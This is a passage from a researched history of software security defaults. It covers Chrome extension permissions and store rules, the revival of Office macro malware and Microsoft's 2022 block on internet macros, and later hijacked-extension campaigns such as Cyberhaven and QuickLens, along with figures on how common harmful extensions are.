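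Carlini and colleagues argued for banning unsafe coding practices and estimated the vulnerabilities each ban would prevent and the breakage it would cause among the 100 extensions.

| Ban | Flaws prevented | Extensions needing changes | Extensions losing a feature permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts sent over HTTP, and scripts mixed into a page's HTML | 47 | 80 | 0 |
| Turning text into code with functions such as eval | 3 | 32 | 2 |
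| Data sent over HTTP | 20 | 29 | 14 |

The two bans in the first row would have prevented 47 of the 50 core flaws. Most of the 80 affected extensions needed only minor repairs, such as moving code into a separate file. Carlini and colleagues recommended these bans and advised against the others, which would permanently break features for less benefit.

On 29 February 2012, the Chromium Blog post *More secure extensions, by default* announced that Chrome would apply a standard policy to any extension using a new version of the manifest. The policy blocked scripts mixed into HTML, scripts from outside the extension's package, and eval. Barth, who wrote the post, cited an earlier count from the Berkeley study, in which such rules would have stopped 49 of 51 core flaws. Carlini and colleagues say their work partly motivated the change.

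Google introduced the rules gradually. Users could still install old extensions, and developers chose when to switch to the new manifest, although Barth expected the store to require it of new extensions eventually. Some of the rules were only defaults. In *eval() re-allowed in manifest v2*, a September 2012 discussion among extension developers, John J. Barton found that a developer could turn eval back on with one phrase in the manifest. Chrome still rejected policies that allowed scripts from ordinary HTTP addresses. The result was close to what Carlini and colleagues had recommended, because the most dangerous practice stayed forbidden while the few extensions that depended on eval could keep using it.

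During these years, Mozilla made privilege separation optional for Firefox extensions. Its Jetpack kit let developers divide an extension into sandboxed parts with different privileges, but they moved few existing extensions to it.

The case for mandatory rules is strong where a browser can check compliance, as it can with the address a script came from, but weaker where safety depends on the developer's judgement. Chrome had required extensions to separate content scripts from the extension's core from the start, yet more than a third of developers undermined the separation with careless messages. *EmPoWeb* (2019) examined the messages that Chrome, Firefox and Opera extensions accepted from web pages, and still found many extensions that a page could exploit to reach private data.

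### When the task needs every page

A permission system cannot protect much if extensions need nearly all the permissions. An ad blocker has to examine every page for advertisements, and a password manager has to fill in forms on any site. In *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions*, Palant (2016), a developer of Adblock Plus, writes that Chrome warned people installing the extension that it could "read and change all your data on the websites you visit". Worried users asked whether it was spying on them. Palant replied that it was not, but conceded that nothing in the permission system prevented it.

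Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Chrome Extensions*, listed the permissions of the 30 most popular Chrome extensions in May 2011, and found that 19 could reach every website. Heule, Rifkin and colleagues (2015), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in April 2015. The share of extensions that triggered the warning about all websites rose with popularity:

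| Most popular Chrome extensions | Share with the warning |
|---|---|
| Top 500 | Over 71% |
| Top 250 | 74% |
| Top 100 | 82% |
| Top 50 | 88% |

Heule and colleagues did not check how many of these extensions needed such wide access. Some surely did not need it, because Chrome gave developers a reason to ask for too much. If an update required a new permission, Chrome disabled the extension until the user approved it, and Palant says a significant percentage of users never did. Developers who expected to need more access later were better off requesting it at the start. Google later let extensions request some permissions while running, when the user could see the reason, but Palant points out that this does not suit work done in the background.

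Users also learned little about any particular extension from warnings they saw frequently. People had paid little attention to Android's permission lists, and Chrome's most common warning was the same for a good ad blocker and one that spied on users. Palant accused Google of using the warning to shift blame to users. A Chromium developer replied that nobody had designed it for that purpose. Palant admitted exaggerating but maintained that the result was bad for users.

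Even a narrow permission could allow more than its wording suggested. Liu and colleagues built a test extension with access only to Yahoo's websites. It could make the browser send a request to Google by changing the address of an element on a Yahoo page to one at Google. They used this method to flood a site with traffic, but it could also send data to another site, since an address can contain text copied from the page.

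Heule and colleagues proposed controlling where an extension can send data instead of what it can read. This is the confinement problem that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. An extension that counted unread messages could open Gmail, but after that it could communicate only with Gmail. An extension such as Google Dictionary needs to send data out, so the user would select a word and choose "Share with…" from the browser's own menu. Under this preliminary design, many common extensions would need no permission warning, and the few remaining warnings would be more meaningful.

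Chrome kept its permission lists. Kantra (2025) reported a study by the news site Cybernews in which 86 of the 100 most popular Chrome extensions requested high-risk permissions at installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the extension.

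## Macros return and Microsoft changes the default, 2014–2026

*VBA is not dead!* (Szappanos, 2014) described macro malware as practically extinct over the previous five years, but in early 2014 it came back. Criminals wrote the new macros in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), the successor to WordBasic. Each macro downloaded a program from the internet and ran it, rather than copying itself from file to file as Concept and Melissa had. Office no longer ran macros without the user's permission, so the criminals used the document's text to persuade readers to allow them.

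### Why macro attacks came back

*Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence* (Lagadec, 2019) dates the lull in macro attacks to 2004–2013, after Office 2000, XP and 2003 had disabled unsigned macros by default. Attackers exploited bugs in Office instead. *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (Check Point Research, 2022) adds that macro attacks also declined because virus writing had become a business, and VBA was a poor tool for recording keystrokes or stealing card details.

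That second obstacle disappeared once criminals realized that a macro only had to fetch a more capable program. Documents also had an advantage over programs as attachments. Lemos (2014), in *Visual Basic Rises Again as a Document Malware Scripting Language*, reports that most people had learned not to open emailed programs and that some companies blocked them.

Microsoft had meanwhile made macros easier to switch on. Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, compared the default warnings in successive versions of Office:

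| Version | What the user saw | How to run the macros from there |
|---|---|---|
| Office 97 | A dialog warning of viruses | Click "Enable Macros" |
| Office 2000, XP and 2003 | A message that opened the document with macros disabled | Not possible |
| Office 2007 | A bar above the document with an "Options" button | Open a second dialog that explains the risk, choose to enable the macros, click OK |
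| Office 2010 and 2013 | A bar with an "Enable Content" button | Click the button |

Dormann called the 2010 design a step backwards. Microsoft had presumably wanted to simplify the choice, but the new bar didn't mention what macros could do and offered only one obvious action. Clicking on the words "Macros have been disabled" brought up an explanation, but Dormann discovered this only when the article was nearly finished.

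A typical attack in 2014 went as follows:

1. The victim receives a Word document by email and opens it. Word disables the macro and shows the bar.
2. The page contains a blurred picture of a transaction report. Text above it explains that the reader must enable macros to see the full content, and an arrow points to the place to click.
3. The victim clicks.
4. The macro downloads a program from an address written into its code, saves it in one of the user's folders and starts it. The program usually also registers itself to run whenever the computer starts.

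Szappanos counted at least 75 variants between the end of January and when the article was written. Of 74 documents examined, 60 used the same downloading method, and most of those shared an author name and a creation date. Somebody seems to have kept revising one file, which had reached revision 91. One fake document carried a message that Sophos software had encrypted its contents, while others were labelled confidential or gave no reason. According to Lemos, macros rose from 6% of the document malware seen by Sophos, a security company, in June 2014 to 28% in July.

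Since Word 97, Microsoft's warnings had relied on readers to judge a macro by the document it came in, and attackers now wrote the document to influence that judgement. Szappanos told readers that no genuine document needs macros just to display its text. This rule is sound, but it only helps people who know it and remember it when an urgent invoice arrives.

Security software had trouble with these documents too. Check Point Research began collecting them automatically in 2015, using software that read the text in their pictures, and eventually found hundreds of thousands. Attackers responded by distorting the pictures so that people could read them but the software could not. In March 2016, Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reported that 98% of the Office-targeted threats detected by its business email service used macros. The US government's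 cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned of the revival that June in *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016).

### Protected View

Office 2010 had also introduced a much stronger protection than the macro bar, Protected View, which opens risky files in a read-only sandbox. *Protected View in Office 2010*, by the Microsoft engineer Vikas Malhotra, explains that Office runs two copies of the program. One draws the window and its buttons and has the user's ordinary authority. The other reads the document at the low integrity level that Windows Vista introduced, with further rights removed. When the second copy needs a file or a setting, it must request it from the first, which can grant or refuse the request.

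Microsoft used Protected View mainly for files from the internet and attachments opened in Outlook. Macros didn't run in it, but it was chiefly a defence against malformed documents that exploited bugs in Office. An attacker who took over the sandboxed copy of Word would still have to escape the sandbox before changing the user's documents.

Protected View also let Microsoft remove some prompts. Before opening an attachment, Outlook used to ask whether it came from a trustworthy source, a question Malhotra found extremely hard to answer without seeing the file. Protected View's sandbox let people read the document before deciding whether to trust it.

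This worked well against exploits, because anyone who only wanted to read a document could stay in the sandbox. It helped less against macros, because users saw the attacker's message before deciding whether to leave the sandbox. The message told them to leave it by clicking "Enable Editing" and then to click "Enable Content", and following those instructions was as dangerous as before.

### A block for administrators

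In March 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a policy to block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet. Its announcement illustrates the policy with James, a fictional employee who opens a hostile attachment and follows the instructions to leave Protected View. Word then shows a notice that his administrator has blocked the macros, with no button to override the decision. James becomes suspicious and alerts the IT department.

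Macros in the company's own files still worked, so an administrator could allow them in a colleague's expense form while blocking them in a stranger's invoice. Customers asked for the same feature in Office 2013, and Microsoft added it that September, according to its *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection* (2016).

But companies had to turn the policy on. Dormann recommended going further and disabling macros for everyone who didn't need them. A company of 10,000 where ten people in finance use macros in Excel has no reason to let the other 9,990 run them, or to let those ten run them in Word. This applies least privilege to people and programs, though each macro that runs still has all of its user's authority.

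### The Mark of the Web

Office can identify a file from the internet by its Mark of the Web, a small record that Windows stores alongside the file's contents when a browser or mail program saves it. The record includes a zone number: 0 for the user's own computer, 1 for the local network, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. By default, Windows marks only files from zones 3 and 4.

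Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out what current versions of Office do when someone opens a marked file containing macros:

1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, a folder exempt from the checks, the macros run.
2. If the macros carry the signature of a publisher that the computer already trusts, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
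4. If the user had already enabled macros in this file before the default changed, they run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

The 2022 change affected only the fifth step. Before it, Office normally showed the yellow bar with the "Enable Content" button. Office now shows a red banner with the message that Microsoft has blocked the macros because the source is untrusted. The banner has a button for learning more but none for running the macros. A user can still save the file, open its Properties window in Windows and tick "Unblock", which removes the mark. An attacker can describe these steps in the document, but guiding a stranger through them is much harder than pointing to the "Enable Content" button.

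Files the user made don't have the mark, so Office can leave them alone and apply stricter rules to files from strangers. Older warnings treated both kinds of file alike. The mark does not show whether a macro is harmful.

A file can also lose its mark, or never receive one. Windows can store the mark only on disks that use the NTFS format, so the mark disappears when someone copies the file to a memory stick formatted as FAT32. Files that Microsoft's OneDrive program automatically copies to a computer don't receive a mark.

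### The change and its reversal

Microsoft announced the new default on 7 February 2022, in *Helping users stay safe* (2022). In a passage quoted by Thurrott, Kellie Eickmeyer, who wrote the announcement, explained that users could still enable macros by clicking a button and often did so without knowing the danger. On 12 April the block reached customers testing early versions, and on 6 June it reached the Current Channel, the standard source of updates for subscribers.

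About a month later Vince Hardwick, a software developer, tried to reproduce the red banner and couldn't. He asked about it in a comment on Microsoft's announcement, and an employee replied that the company had begun withdrawing the change "based on feedback received", according to The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns*. Microsoft had not yet told its customers. It later said the withdrawal was temporary, and resumed the change on 27 July.

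Many of the complaints were about files from sources the users knew. In *Security Risk* (2022), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, users reported that Excel had suddenly blocked workbooks on their own companies' file servers. Office treated a server as part of the internet if users reached it by its numerical address instead of its name. The files often had no "Unblock" box, so the official instructions didn't help. One user couldn't work on a project with a deadline approaching. Another, whose business shared Excel files through OneDrive, wrote that the update had "wiped out" the firm, and found a solution only after many calls to Microsoft support.

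Signing their macros did not spare small software companies from the block. *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!* (akountourides, 2022) describes the case of a company whose web service produced Word reports containing macros. The company had signed all its macros, but Office ran them only on computers that already trusted the company as a publisher, and each client had to arrange that separately. When three of the company's employees tried to do so, each had a different experience, and none matched Microsoft's instructions. The owner suggested that Microsoft keep a list of approved publishers or keep the old button for signed macros.

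The second suggestion would have weakened the block considerably. A criminal can buy or steal a certificate, as the ActiveX cases showed, and a reader who falls for a fake invoice is unlikely to be put off by an unfamiliar company name. The complaint about setting up trust was fair, though. Microsoft's instructions were hard to follow, and at one point they told users to clear the "Unblock" box when they needed to tick it. A participant in the discussion of Bradley's *Dear Microsoft, don’t give up on this please!* noticed the mistake and reported it, and Microsoft corrected it.

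Security specialists objected to the withdrawal. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it a terrible idea because she had lost track of how many campaigns against civil society had used macros. Hardwick was angry because his company had just paid for a certificate and repaired its products in time for the change, and Microsoft then reversed it without notice.

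Microsoft restored the same block with better documentation. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* compared the two versions of the instructions and found about a thousand new words, mostly a table of ways to unblock trusted files. It reasonably concluded that Microsoft could have published the additions without suspending the protection. People had complained quickly, as Saltzer and Schroeder predicted they would about strict defaults. The faults they reported were mainly in how companies had set up their networks and how Microsoft had explained the exceptions.

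Companies on slower update schedules received the block between October 2022 and January 2023. Microsoft extended it to Project, its planning program, only in August 2024, and it does not apply to Office on a Mac.

### How far macro attacks fell

The available figures come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. They count what each company saw in its customers' mail, not how many computers criminals infected.

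Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The figure covers both VBA macros and the older Excel 4 macros, which Microsoft announced in October 2021 it would also disable. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns using VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many using Excel 4 macros. By early 2023 there were hardly any campaigns using either type.

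IBM's security researchers found the same pattern in their own data. In 2023, they saw 93% less spam carrying documents with VBA macros than in 2022, and almost none after late March.

Most of the period Proofpoint measured for the first of these figures came before June 2022, when the VBA block reached ordinary subscribers. Attackers must therefore have begun changing their methods because of the announcements, before the new default had stopped many of their emails. A few large groups also strongly influence such counts. Emotet, a criminal operation that sent macros in huge numbers, caused a spike in March 2022 by itself, and the last macro emails IBM saw in 2023 came from Emotet and one other group.

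Even so, the collapse is too large and lasting for chance or one group's habits to explain it well. Two companies saw it in different data, one counting campaigns and the other emails. Its timing also fits Microsoft's decisions much better than it fits any effect of the warnings between 2014 and 2021.

### Where the attackers went

Attackers first avoided the mark by putting the hostile file inside a disk image, a single file that Windows opens as if it were a separate disk. Windows marked the downloaded image but not the files inside it, so a Word document in the image opened with the old "Enable Content" button. Many attackers replaced the Office file with a Windows shortcut, which looks like a document but can run a command when someone opens it.

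Proofpoint found that the number of campaigns using shortcut files rose by 1,675% between October 2021 and June 2022. It doesn't give the starting number, which was probably small. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71, for example, would produce the same percentage. Use of container files and shortcuts combined rose by nearly 175%, which is a better guide to how much activity shifted. At least ten of the criminal groups Proofpoint tracked had started using shortcuts since February 2022.

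In November 2022 Microsoft changed Windows so that files inside a disk image also received the mark. By 2023 disk images in the common ISO format made up only 3% of the archives and containers in IBM's data. IBM attributes the decline mainly to email filters, which can block disk images without much trouble because people rarely email them for legitimate reasons.

Other replacements were also short-lived. Early in 2023 several groups hid scripts in files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM saw very little of this after March, and in April Microsoft began blocking dangerous files inside OneNote documents. Some groups had turned to *HTML smuggling*, in which a web page attached to an email assembles a hostile file on the victim's computer. Its use fell by 96% in 2023, probably because security software began detecting it.

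The methods that lasted relied on things companies cannot easily block. Criminals increasingly put links in emails or in attached PDF files, and IBM points out that no company can block every message containing a link. Criminals also returned to exploiting old bugs, and the one IBM saw most often in 2023 was a flaw in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had fixed in November 2017.

Before the change, Check Point Research had argued that even an imperfect block would hurt unskilled criminals, who resented every expense and might give up if they had to buy a way around it. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) gives this some support. It describes groups that once used the same predictable routine but now kept experimenting, without finding any technique reliable enough for all of them to adopt. The old routine had worked for about eight years, and the several that replaced it each worked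 for a few months.

None of this shows that fewer people became victims. Groups that had used macros were still breaking into companies in 2023, and IBM links some of those break-ins to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for payment. IT Brew's *After some block and forth Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) reports that the security company Expel found that macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files had started 82% of the incidents it judged likely to lead to ransomware in early 2022. Blocking macros left the JavaScript route open, and a program that a user starts by opening a script has the same authority as one that a macro downloads. The change made attacks harder and less predictable for criminals, but it did not reduce the authority of the programs they delivered.

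### ActiveX and VBScript

Office documents could still contain ActiveX controls long after Microsoft had left them out of its Edge browser. By default, Office asked the user before enabling them. Microsoft disabled the controls by default in Office 2024, released in October 2024, and in the subscription version from April 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *ActiveX will be disabled by default in Microsoft Office Apps* (2024).

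*ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365* (Patel, 2025) explains that the old prompt let attackers persuade people to enable dangerous controls. Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio now block ActiveX controls entirely, though some still appear in documents as static images.

Turning ActiveX back on is riskier than unblocking a macro, which affects only one file. Microsoft warns that the ActiveX setting applies to every file in all four programs. Someone who changes it to use one old form therefore also restores the old prompt for any hostile document that arrives later. Administrators can prevent this by setting the policy for the whole organisation.

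Microsoft is also retiring VBScript, the language used to write the ILOVEYOU worm. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) set out three phases. Windows would still include VBScript at first, then disable it by default in about 2026 or 2027, and finally remove it on a date Microsoft had not yet set. Many legitimate macros depend on VBScript, for instance to search text for patterns, and their developers will have to rewrite them before the last phase.

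For new work, Microsoft offers tools with less authority. Office Scripts automate Excel, but a script can reach only the workbook, not the rest of the computer. Web add-ins run in a browser component inside Office, and each has a manifest that declares how much of a document it may read or change. The budget script from the start of this history would work within either limit. Neither tool can do everything that VBA can, so companies with elaborate macros have good reason to keep them.

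### Why the fix took until 2022

Microsoft had the technology to block macros in downloaded files by default years before it did so. Office already used the Mark of the Web in 2010 to decide which files to open in Protected View, and from 2016 administrators could block macros in files with that mark. Customers had to find that setting and turn it on themselves until 2022.

The block was hardest to get for the people who needed it most. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* notes that it was difficult for small businesses and home users to turn on. Microsoft's guide says policies are available only with the enterprise edition of its subscription, not the business edition. Check Point Research gives the example of a 17-year-old with a free virus scanner and no IT department, and argues that only Microsoft could protect her.

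Slow distribution accounts for some of the delay. Lagadec estimates that, before subscriptions, a change in Office took two or three years to reach everyone. A new default in 2016 would therefore have left many people unprotected until 2018 or 2019. But slow distribution was a reason to start early, and it doesn't explain why Microsoft waited until 2022 to announce a new default.

The likelier explanation is the disruption to existing customers. Sophos concluded from the July withdrawal that many companies relied on macros from risky sources and were not yet willing to change how they worked. A company whose spreadsheets stop working after an update knows Microsoft is responsible and complains to it, while one that loses its files to a macro is more likely to blame the criminal or the employee who clicked. Microsoft therefore heard more directly from people harmed by a strict default than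 from people harmed by a lax one, though it has never said publicly how much this influenced its decisions.

Microsoft said in 2022 that it was changing the default because users could be talked into clicking a button. It had described the same trick in March 2016, when it introduced the policy for administrators but left "Enable Content" in place for everyone else.

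## Extension stores, review and hostile updates, 2013–2026

Microsoft's 2022 macro block depends on where the file came from. Google had applied a stricter version of that idea to browser extensions in 2014, when it limited Chrome on Windows to extensions from its own store.

### Installing only from the store

Many ordinary Windows programs came with a companion extension, which Chrome was supposed to install only after asking the user. Kay (2013), in *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions*, reported that attackers were bypassing this prompt and silently installing extensions that changed browser settings, such as the new tab page. This was a leading cause of complaints from Chrome's Windows users, and Google could do little about extensions that were not in its store.

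Kay announced that from January 2014 the stable and beta versions of Chrome for Windows would accept only extensions hosted in the Chrome Web Store. Developers could still load extensions they were working on, and companies could still install private ones by policy. Google began enforcing the rule in May 2014. According to eWeek, Chrome could also disable extensions already installed from elsewhere, until their developers moved them to the store.

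A year later, *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Leichtling, 2015) reported a 75% drop in requests for help with removing unwanted extensions. Such requests are only a rough guide to infections, but a drop this large suggests that the rule worked. Google had exempted the developer channel, a test version of Chrome, so attackers got around the rule by using malicious software to move people to that version and install extensions there. Google closed this gap on Windows and extended the rule to Macs from July 2015.

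A program that can switch a user to another version of Chrome already has the user's authority, so it can read the user's files without an extension. The store rule could not change that, but it gave Google one place to review extensions and remove bad ones.

In 2015 Mozilla began requiring its own signature on every Firefox extension, though developers could still distribute extensions from their own websites. By late 2016, users of the standard release could no longer turn the check off. An Authenticode certificate had identified a publisher, who could then sign any code. Mozilla instead signed each version of an extension itself, so it could refuse particular code.

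In November 2017 Firefox 57 dropped the old full-authority extensions and accepted only those built on a permission system much like Chrome's. Barth and colleagues had found in 2010 that most extensions did not need full authority. Some did, especially those that rebuilt Firefox's toolbars and menus, and their users had to give them up or stay on an old version of the browser.

### Manifest V3 and the ad blockers

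Review is of little use if an extension can download new code afterwards. Chrome's 2012 rules blocked outside scripts by default, but developers could still allow them from HTTPS addresses. Manifest V3, which Google released in November 2020, requires developers to put all of an extension's code in the package they submit (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024, *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*).

Another part of Manifest V3 caused a much longer dispute. Ad blockers had relied on a feature that paused each request a page made, sent the details to the extension and waited for its decision. Google replaced this with Declarative Net Request, in which the extension gives Chrome a list of rules and Chrome does the blocking. Chromium Blog's *Web Request and Declarative Net Request* (2019) presented the change as part of an effort to improve security and privacy, and acknowledged widespread confusion about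 the motives for it.

Google's case had some merit. An extension that only supplies rules doesn't need to see the pages Chrome applies them to, so a simple ad blocker could work without the access to every website that had worried Adblock Plus users.

Raymond Hill, the developer of the ad blocker uBlock Origin, objected that a fixed list could not replace code that checked each request, and that the proposed limit of 30,000 rules was too low for even one popular filter list. Google later raised the limit. Hill released a reduced version, uBlock Origin Lite. The original stopped working in Chrome when Google ended support for older extensions in 2025. People who wanted the full version could switch to Firefox, which kept the old feature.

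Manifest V3 limited ad blockers more than it limited hostile extensions. It generally stopped extensions from pausing and blocking requests, but they could still watch them. An extension that could read every page before could still do so.

### What an update can change

Chrome installs new versions of extensions automatically, usually without telling the user. Developers don't always fix known flaws. Hsu and colleagues found that half of a group of extensions known to be vulnerable in 2021 were still in the store and still vulnerable two years later. When a developer does publish a fix, automatic updates deliver it to people who would never have looked for it. But the same mechanism also delivers whatever a thief or a new owner of the extension publishes.

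Chrome's main safeguard when an extension updates is a permission check. Chrome disables the extension only if the update needs a permission that requires a further warning, and it installs all other updates silently. This same check had led developers to request too much access at the start.

If a weather extension can read only one forecasting site, a new owner who wanted to steal data from a bank's pages would have to request access to the bank, and users would see a prompt. An ad blocker that can already read every site could start copying the same bank pages after a silent update. The prompt therefore gives the least protection against the most powerful extensions. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) counted 4,169 extensions, out of 101,414 collected from Chrome's store in 2022, that could read the contents of any request the browser sent. Nineteen of them had at least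 500,000 users.

Attackers can prepare for the check. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes an extension that already had access to all sites and contained inactive code. Its owner could have activated the code in a later update without changing the manifest.

Honest developers sometimes trigger the check by reducing an extension's power. In *Permission warning for webRequest migration to declarativeNetRequest*, 馮韋元 (2022) found that moving an extension to Manifest V3 made Chrome disable it, because Chrome counted the new blocking method as an extra permission. The developer feared losing every user over a change that Google required. Other developers suggested a variant of the permission that works only on sites the extension can already access. In *Optimize the prompt of declarativeNetRequest permission*, 唐雪见 (2022) welcomed the same advice because the variant seemed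 safer and showed no prompt.

An extension keeps its permissions when it gets a new owner. John Tuckner, who founded the extension security company Secure Annex, bought an extension called "Website Blocker" for $50, paid Google $5 to transfer it, and changed it to redirect traffic. He told CyberScoop that it was "absolutely impossible" for users to know when an extension changed owners.

### Cyberhaven: a stolen right to publish

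In December 2024 attackers took over an extension without buying it. Cyberhaven, a data security company, distributed a Chrome extension to its customers. The company's preliminary analysis, by Cyberhaven (2024), and Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, give this sequence:

1. On 24 December the attackers wrote to the support address that Cyberhaven had published for its extension. The message claimed that the extension broke Google's policies and might be removed from the store.
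2. An employee followed the link to a genuine Google page, which asked whether to give an outside application called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to the account. The employee agreed.
3. The attackers now had the right to publish. They took a clean copy of the extension, added their own code and uploaded it as version 24.10.4.
4. The new version passed Google's review.
5. From 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December, customers' browsers began to install it automatically.
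6. The code fetched instructions from the attackers' server. When a user visited Facebook while logged in, it copied the access token, details of any advertising accounts, and the cookies that kept the user logged in.
7. Cyberhaven discovered the attack at 11:54 p.m. on 25 December and removed the malicious version within an hour. The code was active until 2:50 a.m., about 25 hours after it started.

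The employee had multi-factor authentication and Google's strongest account protection, but neither produced a prompt because both protect logins, and the attackers didn't need to log in as the employee. They needed the employee to click once to approve a permission request on Google's own website. Ting first said that the attackers had compromised the employee's credentials, but Cyberhaven reported in its technical analysis that the credentials were safe.

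The attackers also did not need Cyberhaven's code-signing keys, which Ting says they never obtained. Users' browsers accepted the new version because it came from Cyberhaven's account in the extension store.

Manifest V3's ban on remote code would not have prevented the theft, because the hostile code was in the package that Google reviewed. The server supplied only data, including which website to target and where to send what the code collected. To catch the theft in review, a reviewer would have had to recognize what the code was for.

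A week later, The Record's *Hackers target dozens of VPN and AI extensions for Google Chrome* reported that researchers had found 36 compromised extensions with about 2.6 million users in total, though it was unclear whether one group was behind them all. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) traced the Cyberhaven attack to a campaign that had been running for months.

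### QuickLens: a change of owner

QuickLens let people search for anything on their screen with Google Lens, Google's image search. Its developer listed it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it, according to The Hacker News. It gained about 7,000 users and a "Featured" badge from Google. The store showed a new owner from 1 February 2026, who released a hostile update on 17 February.

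The search tool still worked, but the update also gave the attackers a way to run any script they liked:

1. The extension made Chrome remove the security headers from every page. These are instructions that a website sends with a page, and they can include the site's own Content Security Policy.
2. Every five minutes, the extension contacted the attackers' server for JavaScript and saved it as text.
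3. On each page the user opened, it added an invisible image one pixel wide and attached the saved text as code to run when the image loaded.
4. Chrome ran the code as part of the page. A strict policy from the website would normally have blocked it, but the extension had already removed the policy.

Removing the headers also exposed users to other attackers. Annex researchers quoted in TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* warned of clickjacking, in which a hostile website hides a real page under a decoy so that visitors click the real page's buttons without seeing them.

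Google's reviewers could not have found the final attack in the package, since it existed only on the server and in users' browsers. Tuckner pointed out that anyone reading the source code would see only a function that created images. The method also shows a limit of isolated worlds, which had stopped hidden scripts in web pages from using an extension's powers. QuickLens's scripts had only the authority of the page they ran in, which on a bank's website was enough to steal from the user.

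This update did trigger the permission check. HEAL Security reports that the update added two permissions, including the variant that developers had recommended to each other as needing no prompt, and that most users saw an ordinary request to approve the new version. The request could not show that the owner had changed 16 days earlier, so users who liked the tool had little reason to refuse.

The same developer had transferred a smaller extension, ShotBird, which also became hostile. It displayed a fake Chrome update and told users to paste a command into Windows. Because users ran the command themselves, Chrome's sandbox did not restrict it, and the program it downloaded ran outside the browser with the user's authority over the whole computer.

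### Nineteen extensions in August 2026

QuickLens turned out to be part of a larger operation. In *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, published on 27 August 2026, Zanki (2026) of the security company Socket reported 18 hostile extensions for Chrome and one for Microsoft's Edge. Socket linked them to activity going back to February 2024.

The attackers had built 14 of the 19 extensions and bought the other five, including QuickLens, according to The Hacker News' *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Found With Wallet-Stealing and Crypto-Draining Code* (2026). The ones they built included currency converters and tools for checking website traffic. The attackers typically published a clean version, waited for people to install it and then added the hostile code in an update. Review at publication would have found nothing wrong with the clean version,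 because the hostile code had not been added yet.

Buying an existing extension was a quicker way to reach people. One purchased extension, which restored right-clicking on websites that disable it, had around 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge. According to CyberInsider, Socket found that these extensions kept a connection open to the attackers' server, which could send encrypted scripts for them to store and run later. One extension had received 16 scripts. Some emptied cryptocurrency wallets or showed fake recovery pages to obtain the owner's recovery phrase, and one recorded what people typed into password fields on any website.

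The extensions used Declarative Net Request to strip websites' security policies before injecting their scripts. Google had promoted that feature as a safer way to block advertisements, but its rules can also change a page's headers. An extension with access to every site can therefore use it to weaken security on every site.

TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) suggests that Google's hopes for Manifest V3 may have been wishful thinking. That criticism is fair when applied to the ban on remote code, which these attackers evaded by running the code in web pages. The ban still has some value because it blocks the simplest method, and attackers must now strip headers first, which gives investigators something to look for.

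### How common harmful extensions are

These cases show what an attacker can do but not how often such attacks happen. Three research groups have used the labels Google attaches to extensions it removes, which distinguish malware from lesser policy violations.

Hsu and colleagues counted 10,426 extensions that Google had removed as malware between July 2020 and May 2023, about 4% of the extensions in their data. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) followed the store from March 2020 to March 2024 and found 5,647 extensions labelled as malware among 366,617, or about 1.5%. Google responded to the first study by putting the share at under 1%, according to Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’*.

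The figures differ partly because the researchers counted every extension that appeared over several years, while Google was describing the store at the time. Hsu and colleagues found that malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days and harmless extensions for 1,152. Weighted by those times, malware would make up roughly 1.5% of the store on a typical day, not far from Google's figure.

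The labels are also unreliable. Moreno and colleagues found hundreds of nearly identical wallpaper extensions, some of which Google had labelled as malware, some as policy violations and some as minor violations. They also examined 90 popular extensions labelled as malware and found no clear reason for the label in 29 of them. Since some malware labels may be wrong and malware that Google hasn't noticed has no label, the true share could be lower or higher.

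The number of victims depends mostly on a few popular extensions. The malware in Hsu and colleagues' data had about 280 million installations in total, counting anyone with two such extensions twice. A quarter of these extensions had more than 5,000 users, whereas three-quarters of harmless ones had 220 or fewer. Rated malware scored almost as highly as other extensions, so ratings did not help users identify it.

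Google took a long time to remove it:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues: average time from a malicious extension's last update to its removal | 380 days |
| Moreno and colleagues: median time from release of the offending version to removal, malware only | 282 days |
| Moreno and colleagues: share of all extensions removed for any breach that lasted less than a month | 13% |

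These delays are much longer than the 25 hours that Cyberhaven's attackers had. Cyberhaven was a security company watching its own product, but most hostile extensions have no honest owner to report them. Antivirus companies rarely help either. When Moreno and colleagues looked up the 5,647 malware extensions in VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many virus scanners, it had no record of 95% of them.

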